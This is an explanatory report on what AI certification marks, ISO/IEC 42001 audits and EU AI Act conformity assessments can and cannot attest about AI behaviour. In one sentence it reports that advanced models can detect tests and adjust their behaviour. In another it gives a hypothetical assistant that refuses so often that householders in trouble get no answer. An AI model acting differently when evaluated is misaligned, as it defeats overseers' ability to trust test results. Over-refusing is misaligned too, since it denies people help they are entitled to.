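# What third-party ethics certification marks can attest about AI behaviour

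## What a certification mark is and how it is backed

A certification mark is a sign that a company may display after an outside body has checked something against published requirements and found that it meets them. Shoppers see marks on Fairtrade coffee and Energy Star fridges. Industrial buyers ask their suppliers for ISO 9001, which concerns how a company manages quality. Marks for artificial intelligence are more recent. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the field and found seven programmes and proposals, two of them courses for individuals. Malta's government opened a scheme for AI systems in summer 2020, but nobody had applied by May 2021.

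Many more schemes now exist, some certifying a company's procedures and others a tested version of a product. Buyers mostly want to know how the system will behave once their own customers start using it. How well a mark supports a prediction about that depends on how the mark is backed.

### From standard to mark

Suppose a company called Larkfield sells energy suppliers a chat assistant that answers householders' questions about their bills. Buyers keep asking how Larkfield controls the assistant, so the company seeks a certificate for its AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews it uses to run its AI work.

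Certification starts with a standard, which is a published list of requirements. Larkfield picks ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards but doesn't issue certificates, so a company that claims a certificate from ISO itself is mistaken. ISO also doesn't let anyone use its logo to advertise a certificate.

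To get the certificate, Larkfield has to hire and pay a certifier, which gives the certifier an obvious conflict of interest. The certifier sends an auditor, who reads records and questions staff. The auditor does not necessarily make the final decision. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the ISO/IEC standard that defines the field's terms, treats gathering the information, reviewing whether it is sufficient, and deciding whether Larkfield has met the requirements as separate steps. The certifier issues a statement only after that decision. This whole process is called conformity assessment. Smaller periodic checks, called surveillance audits, follow to keep the statement valid.

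A certifier can itself be accredited, which means that a higher body has formally found it competent and impartial. In September 2025 UKAS, the British accreditation body, was still piloting accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. Its assessors were observing certifiers at work in the UK, the US, China and India. Seven certifiers were close to approval, and twelve more were at an earlier stage. Accreditation bodies are in turn evaluated by their peers, under an arrangement that Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) took over from two older organisations on 1 January 2026. None of these checks assesses Larkfield's assistant again. Accreditation is also optional. ISO advises buyers that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable, so buyers have to find out for themselves whether such a certifier is reputable.

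Larkfield ends up with a certificate, and its routine details matter most. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 8* (2016), a set of slides from an accreditation body, lists what the certificate must include: the company's name and sites, the dates of issue and expiry, the edition of the standard, and the scope, which is the activities, products and services covered at each site. If Larkfield's scope statement reads "operation of customer-service assistants, Leeds", the certificate does not cover the team in Porto that retrains the model. The rules also require Larkfield to report changes without delay, and give as examples changes of ownership, key staff, addresses and scope of operations, and major changes to the management system and its processes. Replacing the assistant's language model is not among the examples, though a strict certifier might count it as a major change.

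A certificate gives its holder the right to display the mark. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2021), the standard on marks, requires that the mark or the information around it identify who issued it and which aspects it covers, such as safety or ethics. Only a mark from a product scheme may appear on a product or its packaging. Bureau Veritas, a large certifier, tells clients in *How to Promote Your Certification* that the mark "covers your management system, not your products", and warns them not to announce that Bureau Veritas has given their products a stamp of approval. These rules developed around physical packaging. A chat assistant has none, and a management-system mark at the foot of the page where householders type their questions is about as close to the product as a mark can get.

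### Declarations, reports, certificates and labels

Larkfield could have vouched for itself instead of paying for certification. ISO/IEC uses the word "declaration" only for this kind of self-attestation, and the term still applies if Larkfield pays a consultant to do the checking under Larkfield's control. Declarations are common and have some value. The CE marking on many lower-risk goods in the EU is based on them.

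The audit report records what the auditor examined, where Larkfield fell short and what it then fixed. Outsiders rarely see it, because the certifier owes its client confidentiality. Anyone may ask the certifier whether a certificate is valid and which standard, scope and location it covers, but IAS lists little else that the certifier must disclose. The certificate itself reduces the report to a statement that Larkfield meets the standard, and by ISO/IEC's definition that statement carries no contractual or legal guarantee of its own. A public label simplifies this further, to a symbol or grade for householders, who will never ask for a certificate.

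### What the certificate is about

The object of certification is what a certificate covers. Cihon and colleagues distinguish products, processes, individuals and organisations. Larkfield could have sought a certificate for version 3.2 of its assistant, its testing process or its chief tester. It sought one for the system it uses to manage all three.

Suppose Larkfield's certificate is entirely accurate. The company keeps a list of risks that includes wrong advice about disconnection. Before each release, staff run 1,000 test conversations and a manager signs off the results. Then a householder with a disconnection notice asks, in a mix of Polish and English, whether last year's payment plan still protects her. The assistant wrongly tells her that it does, and she loses her electricity. Larkfield logs the complaint, finds the cause and adds mixed-language questions to its tests. At the next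 surveillance audit, the auditor finds that the management system works as the standard requires.

*Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by ISO and the accreditation bodies' former association, the IAF, explains that ISO 9001 sets requirements for a company's management system, not its products, and that a certificate does not ensure "100% product conformity". (A broader document replaced the statement in 2019.) But it also tells customers to expect products that consistently meet their requirements, so there is meant to be some link between the management system and the products. That link is plausible for a factory, where a well-run line makes the same part all day. There is much less reason to assume it for an AI assistant that answers open-ended questions from strangers.

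Self-certification by developers has the same limit. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that ISO/IEC 42001 contains no technical specification for individual AI systems. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes pairing the management-system certificate with a separate one for the product. A product certificate would have helped Larkfield's buyers somewhat, because the certifier would have vouched for version 3.2 on a particular set of test conversations. But the set would have included mixed Polish and English only if someone had foreseen the need or happened to include it. Neither certificate covers how the assistant will treat householders next month, so a claim about that needs separate evidence.

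### Ranking the evidence

Financial auditors have assessed evidence for much longer than AI auditors. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, evidence is more reliable when it comes from an independent source rather than an internal one, and when the auditor obtains it directly rather than second-hand. Collecting more poor evidence does not make up for its quality. Evidence must also be relevant to the claim, and for claims about AI behaviour, relevance mostly determines which evidence is useful.

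Documents rank lowest as evidence. A policy on harmful advice shows only that someone wrote it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests a more searching test, which is to look for occasions when the company's safety framework halted or altered a release. Interviews can reveal whether staff know the policy and follow it, but under the PCAOB standard an auditor may never base a conclusion about a control on staff's answers alone. A financial auditor might well trust a good original document more than an interview, but neither reveals much about how software behaves.

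Records of the developer's own tests are the first evidence about the assistant itself. Raw logs of adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave) are much more useful than a summary, because the auditor can see which attacks the testers tried and how the system responded. However, the logs cover only tests that Larkfield chose, and it has an interest in passing them.

Tests by the auditor remove that problem if the auditor has enough access to the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Even with good access, tests can miss rare failures. If an auditor runs 1,000 conversations, sampled at random from real use, and sees no failure, the auditor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. A system that handles 40,000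 conversations a day could still fail up to about 120 times daily. Test sets are seldom random samples of real use, so the true failure rate could be higher than this limit.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) stresses a further difficulty: advanced models can increasingly detect a test and adjust their behaviour. The PCAOB standard warns accountants of a similar problem with people, who may carry out a procedure differently when they are watched.

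Data from use ranks highest. It includes complaints, incident reports, production logs and measurements of how performance drifts. *The Gold in Bias* (2026), a first attempt at a formal scale for AI, likewise puts simulated tests at the bottom and continuous real-world monitoring at the top. Only data from use reflects the householders who actually use the system. But Larkfield holds the logs, and an auditor who accepts Larkfield's selection has highly relevant evidence of doubtful reliability. The auditor would do better to draw the sample and check that nothing is missing. Data from use also arrives late, after the householder has lost her electricity.

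### Why anyone pays for a mark

The economic case for marks is that buyers like Larkfield's cannot see quality. Say a careful assistant is worth £100 a month to a buyer and costs £90 to supply, while a careless one is worth £60 and costs £50. If half the sellers are careful and buyers can't tell which, buyers will offer about £80. Careful sellers lose money at that price and leave, and the price drops to £60. The economist George Akerlof described this in 1970 as a market for lemons, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that AI is now such a market. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73 per cent thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices would do better financially, and 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. They argue that voluntary disclosure does not fix this, since a firm that publishes its system's weaknesses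 gives rivals and plaintiffs information to use against it, while a competitor that stays silent avoids that risk.

Cihon and colleagues divide the attributes buyers can't see into two kinds. Credence attributes, such as bias, show up only as a trend over many observations, so an organisation that collects enough cases can detect them but a single householder can't. Potemkin attributes, such as how thoroughly Larkfield tested before release, can't be seen from outside, however long anyone watches. A certifier with inside access can report on both kinds.

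In the example, a credible mark lets the careful seller charge up to £100 and spend up to £10 of it on certification. It also gives careless sellers an incentive to get the mark without deserving it, and that incentive grows as buyers trust the mark more. If certification costs £5, a careless seller makes £45 a month with the mark and £10 without it.

The paper's main warning is therefore about symbol-substance decoupling, where a company displays the symbol and carries on as before. Its proposed remedies are continuous assessment, independent assessors who gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents, and serious consequences for failure. It also warns of means-ends decoupling, where a company honestly meets the criteria but the criteria don't achieve their purpose. For example, a rule against offensive replies might lead Larkfield to make its assistant refuse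 so often that householders in trouble get no answer. Neither failure is inevitable, and the paper cites studies in which certificates for environmental management were associated with real changes in practice and better environmental performance. On AI, it offers only its authors' own judgements, which are inconsistent about third-party certificates for AI systems. The text rates the link between symbol and substance as "medium", while the table rates it as "high".

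Early in 2023 a UK government body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), asked experts in fields from aerospace to bioethics what had worked for them. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) lists first the lesson that certification tends to be among the last tools to mature, because it needs agreed standards, many of which did not yet exist for AI. The experts also described a tension between robustness and flexibility. Lax schemes risk what CDEI calls a "race to the bottom", in which unfounded certificates discredit sound ones, while rigid schemes fall behind the technology. Good schemes were open about their assessment methods, adjusted their measures as they learned, worked across borders and involved the people affected. Some sustainability labels had failed because consumers did not recognise them.

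CDEI found that the more detailed a cybersecurity certificate is, the shorter it may stay valid, and that a product that changes constantly is difficult to certify at all. This is especially relevant to AI. A certificate for Larkfield's error rate would inform buyers only while version 3.2 runs, whereas one for its management system can last much longer, partly because the certifier vouches for so little about the assistant.

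The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) starts with professional standards for the people who check AI systems. It says the market is too immature to benefit fully from certifying their methods or accrediting their firms, and it does not cover certification of AI products. Cihon and colleagues had rated certificates for individuals lowest, though they had in mind courses for managers and citizens, not auditors. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, in June 2026 investors were already requiring assurance evidence and insurers were considering it when making decisions on cover.

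An investor or insurer who is shown a mark on an AI product has four things to ask:

1. What did the certifier certify: procedures, a product as tested, or behaviour in use? And what does the scope statement leave out?
2. What evidence did the auditor examine, and who produced it?
3. How long does the certificate last, and which changes to the model or the company does it survive?
4. What did the company do differently because of the mark?

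## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying how an organisation manages AI

Larkfield chose ISO/IEC 42001, and Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Salesforce all hold certificates to it. ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, published the standard in December 2023. The certificate covers a company's procedures, not its products, but good procedures ought to affect how a product behaves. The effect depends a lot on who sets the targets and on what an auditor looks at in the few days available.

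### What the company has to do

Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements, in the same order as ISO's other management standards. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) is an unaltered national edition of the text.

Clause 4 requires Larkfield to determine what its AI systems are for, who has a stake in them, what role it plays (developer, supplier, user or several at once), whether climate change is a relevant issue, and what the management system covers. Clause 5 requires its top managers to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Clause 6 covers planning, mainly for risk, and clause 7 covers resources, skills and documentation. Larkfield carries out its plans under clause 8. Clause 9 requires it to measure the results, audit itself and report to top management. Clause 10 requires it to correct any failure to meet a requirement and deal with the cause.

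Most of the AI-specific analysis is in two assessments under clause 6. In the risk assessment, Larkfield starts from its own objectives, writes criteria for which risks are acceptable, and estimates how likely and how serious each risk is. In the impact assessment, it considers how the assistant could affect people and society, both in its intended use and in foreseeable misuse. This includes harm to a householder who loses her electricity after bad advice, even if Larkfield loses no money. Larkfield has to consider the results of the impact assessment in its risk assessment. A manager then approves the plan for dealing with the risks and formally accepts any remaining risk.

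Annex A lists 38 controls, or measures for managing risk. They include recording where training data came from, giving staff a way to raise concerns, giving outsiders a way to report harm, and keeping event logs while the system is in use. Larkfield can leave out controls it considers unnecessary. It compares its own measures with the list, adds any that are missing, and explains in a statement of applicability why it included or excluded controls. It may exclude a control because its own risk assessment did not show a need for it, so two companies with the same certificate may use quite different controls. Annex B gives guidance on each control, but Larkfield need not explain in the statement where it departs from that guidance.

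### How the audit runs

Two further standards govern the audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers audits of all kinds of management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) is a checklist from India's accreditation board for certifiers that reproduces much of both standards.

Larkfield proposes the scope, and the certifier has to make sure that it includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The certifier should object to a scope that covers the Leeds office but leaves out the Porto team that retrains the model, since retraining affects what the assistant tells people. If Porto stays outside the scope, Larkfield still has to include its dependence on Porto in the risk assessment.

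Stage 1 is a document review. The auditor reads Larkfield's policies, its methods for assessing risk and impact, and its statement of applicability, and warns of anything that could become a problem later. According to *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025), an account from inside the certifier Schellman, this stage takes one or two days, and the next usually follows four to twelve weeks later.

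In Stage 2, which takes from three to nine days or more, the auditor checks that the controls are working and that Larkfield follows its own policies and procedures. The rules require the auditor to interview people, observe work, and review documents and records. Other methods, such as putting questions to the assistant, are allowed but not required, so an auditor can complete a valid audit without ever sending the assistant a message. At the closing meeting, the auditor has to tell Larkfield that the evidence came from a sample and that the conclusions therefore carry some uncertainty.

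If Larkfield fails to meet a requirement, the auditor records a nonconformity. The certifier cannot issue a certificate until it has verified that Larkfield has fixed every major nonconformity. If that takes more than six months, the certifier repeats stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, Larkfield needs only an acceptable plan to fix it. The auditor must not suggest solutions, and someone who took no part in the audit makes the final certification decision.

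The certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier carries out a surveillance audit in each of the first two years, and Tamura puts each one at a third of the original audit time. These audits cover complaints, earlier nonconformities, Larkfield's internal audits, any changes, and the use of the mark. Before the certificate expires, the certifier carries out a renewal audit of the whole system. Between scheduled audits, it can audit at short notice or unannounced to investigate a complaint. It must suspend the certificate if the management system has seriously or persistently failed.

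The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* suggests that a new organisation may be able to seek certification before it is fully operational, if it can show suitable procedures, policies and governance. The stage 2 auditor would then have very little practice to sample.

### Following one control

Control A.6.2.4 covers verification and validation, which roughly means checking that the system meets its specification and suits its purpose. The control is a single sentence requiring the company to define and document its measures for doing this and to specify criteria for their use. The guidance in Annex B suggests what to cover, including test methods, how well the test data represent the intended use, acceptable error rates and conditions for release.

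Larkfield's plan might require 1,000 test conversations before each release, with at most five wrong answers about disconnection. In stage 2, an auditor would ask for the plan, choose two releases, say 3.0 and 3.2, and request the results, the test set description and the manager's sign-off for each. If version 3.0 gave nine wrong answers and Larkfield released it anyway, with no record of who agreed to that, the auditor would record a nonconformity. If version 3.2 gave four, its records would be in order. The guidance mentions representative test data, so a good auditor might still ask why all 1,000 conversations were in English, though a hurried one might skip the question.

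Larkfield chose the limit of five itself. The standard's guidance on monitoring uses the F1 score as an example of how a company sets such targets. F1 combines false alarms and misses into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × correct detections ÷ (2 × correct detections + false alarms + misses)

Suppose the assistant has to hand over any conversation about disconnection to a human. In a test with 120 such conversations, it hands over 80 and misses 40, and it also hands over 20 others by mistake. Its F1 score is 160 ÷ (160 + 20 + 40), or about 0.73. That meets a target of 0.70 but not one of 0.90, and a third of the householders who face disconnection never reach a human. In the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, the company chooses both the measure and the target value.

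Under ISO/IEC 42006, one aim of the audit is to ensure that the client has identified the controls its risk assessment calls for. The guidance also suggests basing targets on, for example, expert advice and a comparison with how people did the job without AI. So the auditor can ask for the reasoning behind 0.70 and object if Larkfield has none, but the standard supplies no outside figure to compare 0.70 with. When a system misses its target, the guidance lists the performance requirements among the things the company should reconsider or manage, along with the intended use and the effects on people. Larkfield could therefore respond by lowering the target, if it can justify that.

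At most, this lets the auditor examine the developer's own test records. Complaints and monitoring logs add some data from the system's actual use, though Larkfield decides what to monitor.

### Who audits, and for how long

ISO/IEC 42006 came out in July 2025. According to a preview of the text, iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), every auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection and at least one year related to AI systems. Auditors also need 24 hours of training and recent experience of auditing management systems. A lead auditor needs experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but until the end of 2027 three information-security audits are accepted instead.

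One year of AI-related work is limited experience for judging a frontier developer's test plan. However, the audit team as a whole must understand the kind of AI in scope, and it can bring in technical experts to advise, though they may not audit.

The certifier may not advise its client on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It may not carry out the client's internal audits or outsource the certification audit. The client can say beforehand that it will withhold certain confidential material, such as source code or raw data. The certifier must then decide whether it can audit adequately without that material, and must decline to start if it can't. These rules depend on the auditor actually doing the work, and allegations of fabricated audits have surfaced in the compliance industry.

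The standard also governs how long the audit takes, and the calculation starts from headcount. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, by an audit firm, gives these numbers of auditor days, among others, and attributes them to ISO/IEC 42006:

| People working on AI | Producer (responsible for the full life cycle) | Developer or provider | User | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
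| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 17.5 |

The headcount includes employees and contractors who build, run or monitor the AI systems or manage their risks. The company converts part-time hours to full-time equivalents. If Larkfield has 30 such people in several roles, its first audit takes 11.5 auditor days. Two surveillance audits, each a third as long, bring the total to about 19 auditor days before the renewal audit. The figure can change because certifiers must also consider the client's complexity, its outsourcing and the risks of its products. The table has no column for how many models a company runs or how many people talk to them.

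### Reading the scope of real certificates

The AIQI Consortium points out that an organisation can be a single department under the standard. A large company can therefore hold a certificate that covers only a small part of it.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate in November 2024 for four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. Customers of Transcribe, which turns speech into text, can learn from the certificate that AWS manages the service under the audited system, but not how often it transcribes speech incorrectly. Bedrock is a less straightforward case because it offers models from several developers, and those models can change while Bedrock remains in the certificate's scope.

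Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025. Schellman issued it under accreditation from the American body ANAB. The certificate appears to be current, because Anthropic still listed it in its help centre in July 2026 and the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) was still online in December 2026.

Neither the announcement nor the registry entry gives the certification's scope, so a buyer has to get the certificate from Anthropic's Trust Center. The help-centre article is about commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API, and links to a separate page for the free and personal plans, so it doesn't establish whether the free chatbot is in scope. A company that builds on the API or a parent whose child uses the free version would need the scope statement to know whether the certification covers the product they use.

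A certificate also identifies the statement of applicability it relies on. The *Certificate of Registration* (2025) that the certifier A-LIGN issued to the software company Automation Anywhere runs from 21 October 2025 to 21 October 2028. It relates to the management system "as defined by the scope" and cites version 1.2 of the statement of applicability, dated 4 June 2025. A buyer who wants to know which of the 38 controls Automation Anywhere left out needs that statement. The rules don't require the certifier to provide it, so the buyer has to ask the company.

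### What holders may advertise

ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars companies from putting management-system marks on products or packaging, or using them in any other way that might suggest the product conforms. The certifier's contract must also forbid the company to imply that the certifier has certified a product, service or process. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certificate to carry a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

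Larkfield may still mention its certified management system in the information that accompanies the assistant, if it names itself, the standard and the certifier. If a company goes beyond what is allowed, the certifier must act. NABCB lists measures ranging from a request for correction to withdrawal of the certificate and legal action.

Certificate holders differ in how closely they keep to the spirit of this. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* is fairly careful, presenting the certificate as outside confirmation that AWS takes "proactive steps to manage risks and opportunities". Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023*, a page on the company's compliance site, names Salesforce AI Platform, Agentforce and Slack AI in its title. Naming them is accurate if the scope statement lists them, but a customer who skims the title could easily conclude that Agentforce itself passed a test.

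Anthropic wrote that the certificate validates a framework that includes "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended". That is a claim about Anthropic's procedures. The auditor checks that Anthropic has such procedures and follows them, and Anthropic decides what behaviour is intended. Many readers will wrongly conclude that an outsider verified the behaviour.

Anaplan, which sells planning software, goes further by contrasting vendors who merely say they are transparent and accountable with those who have an audited system that "actually proves those commitments". The audit checks only a sample, and the auditor has to warn the client about uncertainty, so it doesn't prove that much. The certifiers, whose fees are paid by the clients they audit, judge whether any of this wording breaks the rules. They review their clients' use of the mark at every surveillance audit.

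### When the model changes between audits

Suppose Larkfield passes a surveillance audit in January and replaces the language model behind its assistant in March. The certificate stays valid. Under clause 8, Larkfield has to repeat its risk and impact assessments when it proposes a significant change. It also tests the new version, plans its deployment and signs it off as usual. If it buys the model from a supplier, it also has to control that purchase.

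The standard does not define a significant change, so Larkfield decides whether a new model counts as one. Most companies would probably accept that it does. The outcome is harder to predict if the supplier updates the existing model without telling Larkfield, because Larkfield may find out only when its monitoring shows worse results.

The certifier may not learn of the new language model until the following January, since such a change is not among the standard examples of changes that a client must report. The auditor must then review changes since the last visit and record the significant ones. By then the new model has been answering householders for ten months and, at 40,000 conversations a day, has handled about 12 million. The auditor also has no accepted measure of whether the new model performs as consistently as the old one. The AIQI Consortium knows of no widely adopted standard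 that fully covers performance after retraining or a change of technology.

This flexibility is a large part of the appeal for a frontier developer. Anthropic has released new models since January 2025, including Claude Opus 4.7, and a release does not in itself require a new certificate. The drawback is that the certificate gives a buyer no information about any particular model.

Certifiers treat behaviour that nobody tested for in a similar way. A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement, so the assistant can do something harmful without a nonconformity if Larkfield assessed the risk, accepted it and followed its procedures. Certified developers have had incidents with their AI agents in 2026. After an incident, the certifier checks whether the company recorded it, looked for the cause and corrected what needed correcting. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the audit team to be able to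 trace signs of serious harm to the relevant part of the management system, which should at least stop a company from treating every incident as a one-off.

### Uptake, and the case for the standard

Counts of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are unreliable. NovelVista, a training company, cites industry compilations that put the number of certified organisations at about 350 in mid-2026, and notes that ISO keeps no official total. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of ISO's annual survey, covers sixteen standards but not ISO/IEC 42001. It shows 96,709 certificates for information security and about 1.47 million for ISO 9001. Even if the true number for ISO/IEC 42001 were three times NovelVista's figure, the scheme would still be tiny by comparison.

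The number of accredited certifiers is growing, though. UKAS, which was still running its pilot in September 2025, accredited the British Standards Institution in January 2026, according to the think tank CEPA.

Larkfield can't use the certificate as proof that it obeys the law. ISO/IEC 17021-1 notes that a management-system audit is not a legal compliance audit. The EU AI Act covers individual AI systems, and Europe has a separate quality-management standard for the Act, EN 18286.

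The best argument for ISO/IEC 42001 is that it requires a company to record who made decisions about its AI and why. CEPA describes the standard's requirements as assigning responsibility, assessing risks, documenting decisions, monitoring performance and responding to problems. After the wrong advice about disconnection, a company without such a system might be unable to say who decided that English test conversations were enough. Larkfield should be able to produce the test plan, the sign-off and the name of the manager who accepted the remaining risk. A regulator, court or insurer can use these records, though they come too late to help the householder.

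It is harder to tell whether the certificate has changed what its holders do. Anthropic presented its certification as building on work already under way, including its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing risks from its models. AWS reported that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, produced no findings. Without the audit report, outsiders can't tell whether AWS runs its AI management system well or the auditors did not look very hard. A company that starts with no AI procedures probably changes more, because it has to carry out a risk assessment and an impact assessment to get a certificate.

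## The EU AI Act: conformity assessment and the CE marking

ISO/IEC 42001 certification is voluntary, but the EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment for AI systems sold for certain sensitive uses, which the Act calls high-risk. Its requirements apply to each system as well as to the company's procedures. The provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, must complete the assessment and then put the CE marking on the system.

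The CE marking, which already appears on toys, lifts and phone chargers, only sometimes means that an independent body has tested the product, though a shopper could easily assume it always does. For most high-risk AI systems, the provider will do the whole assessment and affix the marking itself. In those cases the CE marking is not a certification mark, because no independent body certifies the system.

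### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, gives exam scoring, CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs third-party assessment. For example, software that keeps a surgical robot's arm away from an artery would count as a safety component, but software that remembers the surgeon's preferred screen layout would not.

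Larkfield's assistant answers questions about bills, which is not a listed use, so it will probably never carry a CE marking under the Act. A tool that scored householders' creditworthiness would need one. A provider can decide that its system poses no significant risk even though it falls in a listed area. The provider must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask to see the assessment, but nobody has to approve it before the system goes on sale.

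The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. Parliament and the Council approved the regulation in June 2026, and it took effect on 27 July. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products. Evidence on whether they change how providers build AI will not be available until then.

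A provider that lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model without any assessment until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An employer shopping for hiring software in 2029 might therefore find one tool with a CE marking and an older one that lawfully has none. Most software changes often enough that the exemption shouldn't last long, but it gives providers a reason to describe each update as minor.

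### Internal control

*Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out two conformity assessment procedures for Annex III systems. One is internal control, which the provider carries out alone. The other involves a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out third-party conformity assessments under an EU law. Providers must use internal control in every Annex III area except biometrics. These seven areas include hiring, credit, education and the courts.

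The procedure is short. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* reproduces it in three steps. Suppose the provider sells CV-sorting software:

1. It verifies that its quality management system, the set of procedures by which it designs, tests and monitors its products, meets Article 17 of the Act.
2. It examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the software meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
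3. It verifies that the way it developed the software, and the way it plans to monitor it after sale, match the documentation.

The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. In ISO/IEC's terms this is a declaration, not a certificate. It should be worth more than most declarations, because the law prescribes what the file must contain, authorities can demand to see it, and providers that break the rules face fines. But all the evidence comes from the company that wants to sell the software, and quite possibly no outsider reads the file until a rejected applicant complains.

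The practical case for starting with internal control is that lawful products would be delayed if every hiring tool and exam grader needed assessment by a notified body and there were too few of these bodies. The Commission can extend notified-body assessment to the other seven areas, but it must first consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

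Buyers can tell the procedures apart by looking at the CE marking. The European Commission's *Article 48* requires the notified body's identification number to follow the marking wherever one took part in the assessment. The number must also appear in advertising that mentions the CE marking. Software sold online carries a digital marking, which users must be able to reach easily through the interface or a machine-readable code. A CE marking on a hiring tool will have no number, and few job applicants are likely to know this means that no notified body took part in the assessment.

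### When an outside body has to take part

| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III | A notified body, or the provider alone if it has fully applied the relevant standards | 2 December 2027 |
| All other Annex III systems | The provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and other products under Annex I, Section A | Whoever the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |

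The biometric systems covered here identify people at a distance, sort them into categories by their bodily features, or infer their emotions. A provider may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications the Commission has adopted instead, to show that its system meets the requirements. If neither exists, or if the provider has applied only part of a standard, the provider must have a notified body assess the system. If the Official Journal lists a standard with a restriction, the notified body must assess the restricted part.

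Providers can choose any notified body with the right designation. If the system is for law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities or for EU institutions, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body instead.

The conformity assessment for AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the product's own law and includes the Act's requirements. The European Union's July amendment added an assessment of the provider's quality management system and periodic audits. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip third-party assessment if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system. Machinery is no longer in this group. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery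 regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Member states designate notified bodies, and *Article 35* of the Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of them and keep it current. Each body may assess only the types of system it is designated for, so the total on the list doesn't show how many bodies can assess a given type. For example, a body designated only for emotion recognition can't assess a system that identifies people in a crowd. The rules were postponed partly because national frameworks for conformity assessment were late.

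To ease the shortage, bodies that already assess medical devices and other Annex I products may also assess the AI inside them, if their existing notification covered certain requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how the procedure assigned to a system affects the requirements its assessor must meet. The body that assessed a hospital's new scanner may therefore not have been vetted in the same way as one that assesses face recognition.

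### From file to certificate

Suppose a company called Gatewell sells football clubs a system that compares the faces of people entering the ground with photographs of banned supporters. This is remote biometric identification. National law allows the clubs to use it, and Gatewell does not sell it to the police.

Gatewell needs a notified body with two of the codes listed in the amended Act, AIB 0201 for remote biometric identification and AIH 0204 for machine-learning systems that process images and video. Gatewell chooses the body, which creates the same conflict of interest as when Larkfield chose its certifier. But Gatewell must declare in writing that it hasn't lodged the same application with another body, so it can't apply to two and keep the more favourable decision.

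Under Annex VII, the notified body first assesses Gatewell's quality management system against Article 17. This part resembles an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, except that the law fixes what the system has to achieve.

The body then examines the technical documentation. Annex IV, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists what this must contain, starting with a general description of the AI system. According to passages of the annex republished by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, the documentation must also explain where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it, and assess the human oversight the system needs. It must include the plan for monitoring the system after sale. Smaller companies can use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

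Gatewell's file describes two million training photographs and a procedure in which two stewards check every alert before anyone stops a spectator. It also reports a test in which Gatewell had 50,000 people who were not on the banned list walk past its cameras. The system wrongly flagged 50 of them, a false-alert rate of 0.1 per cent.

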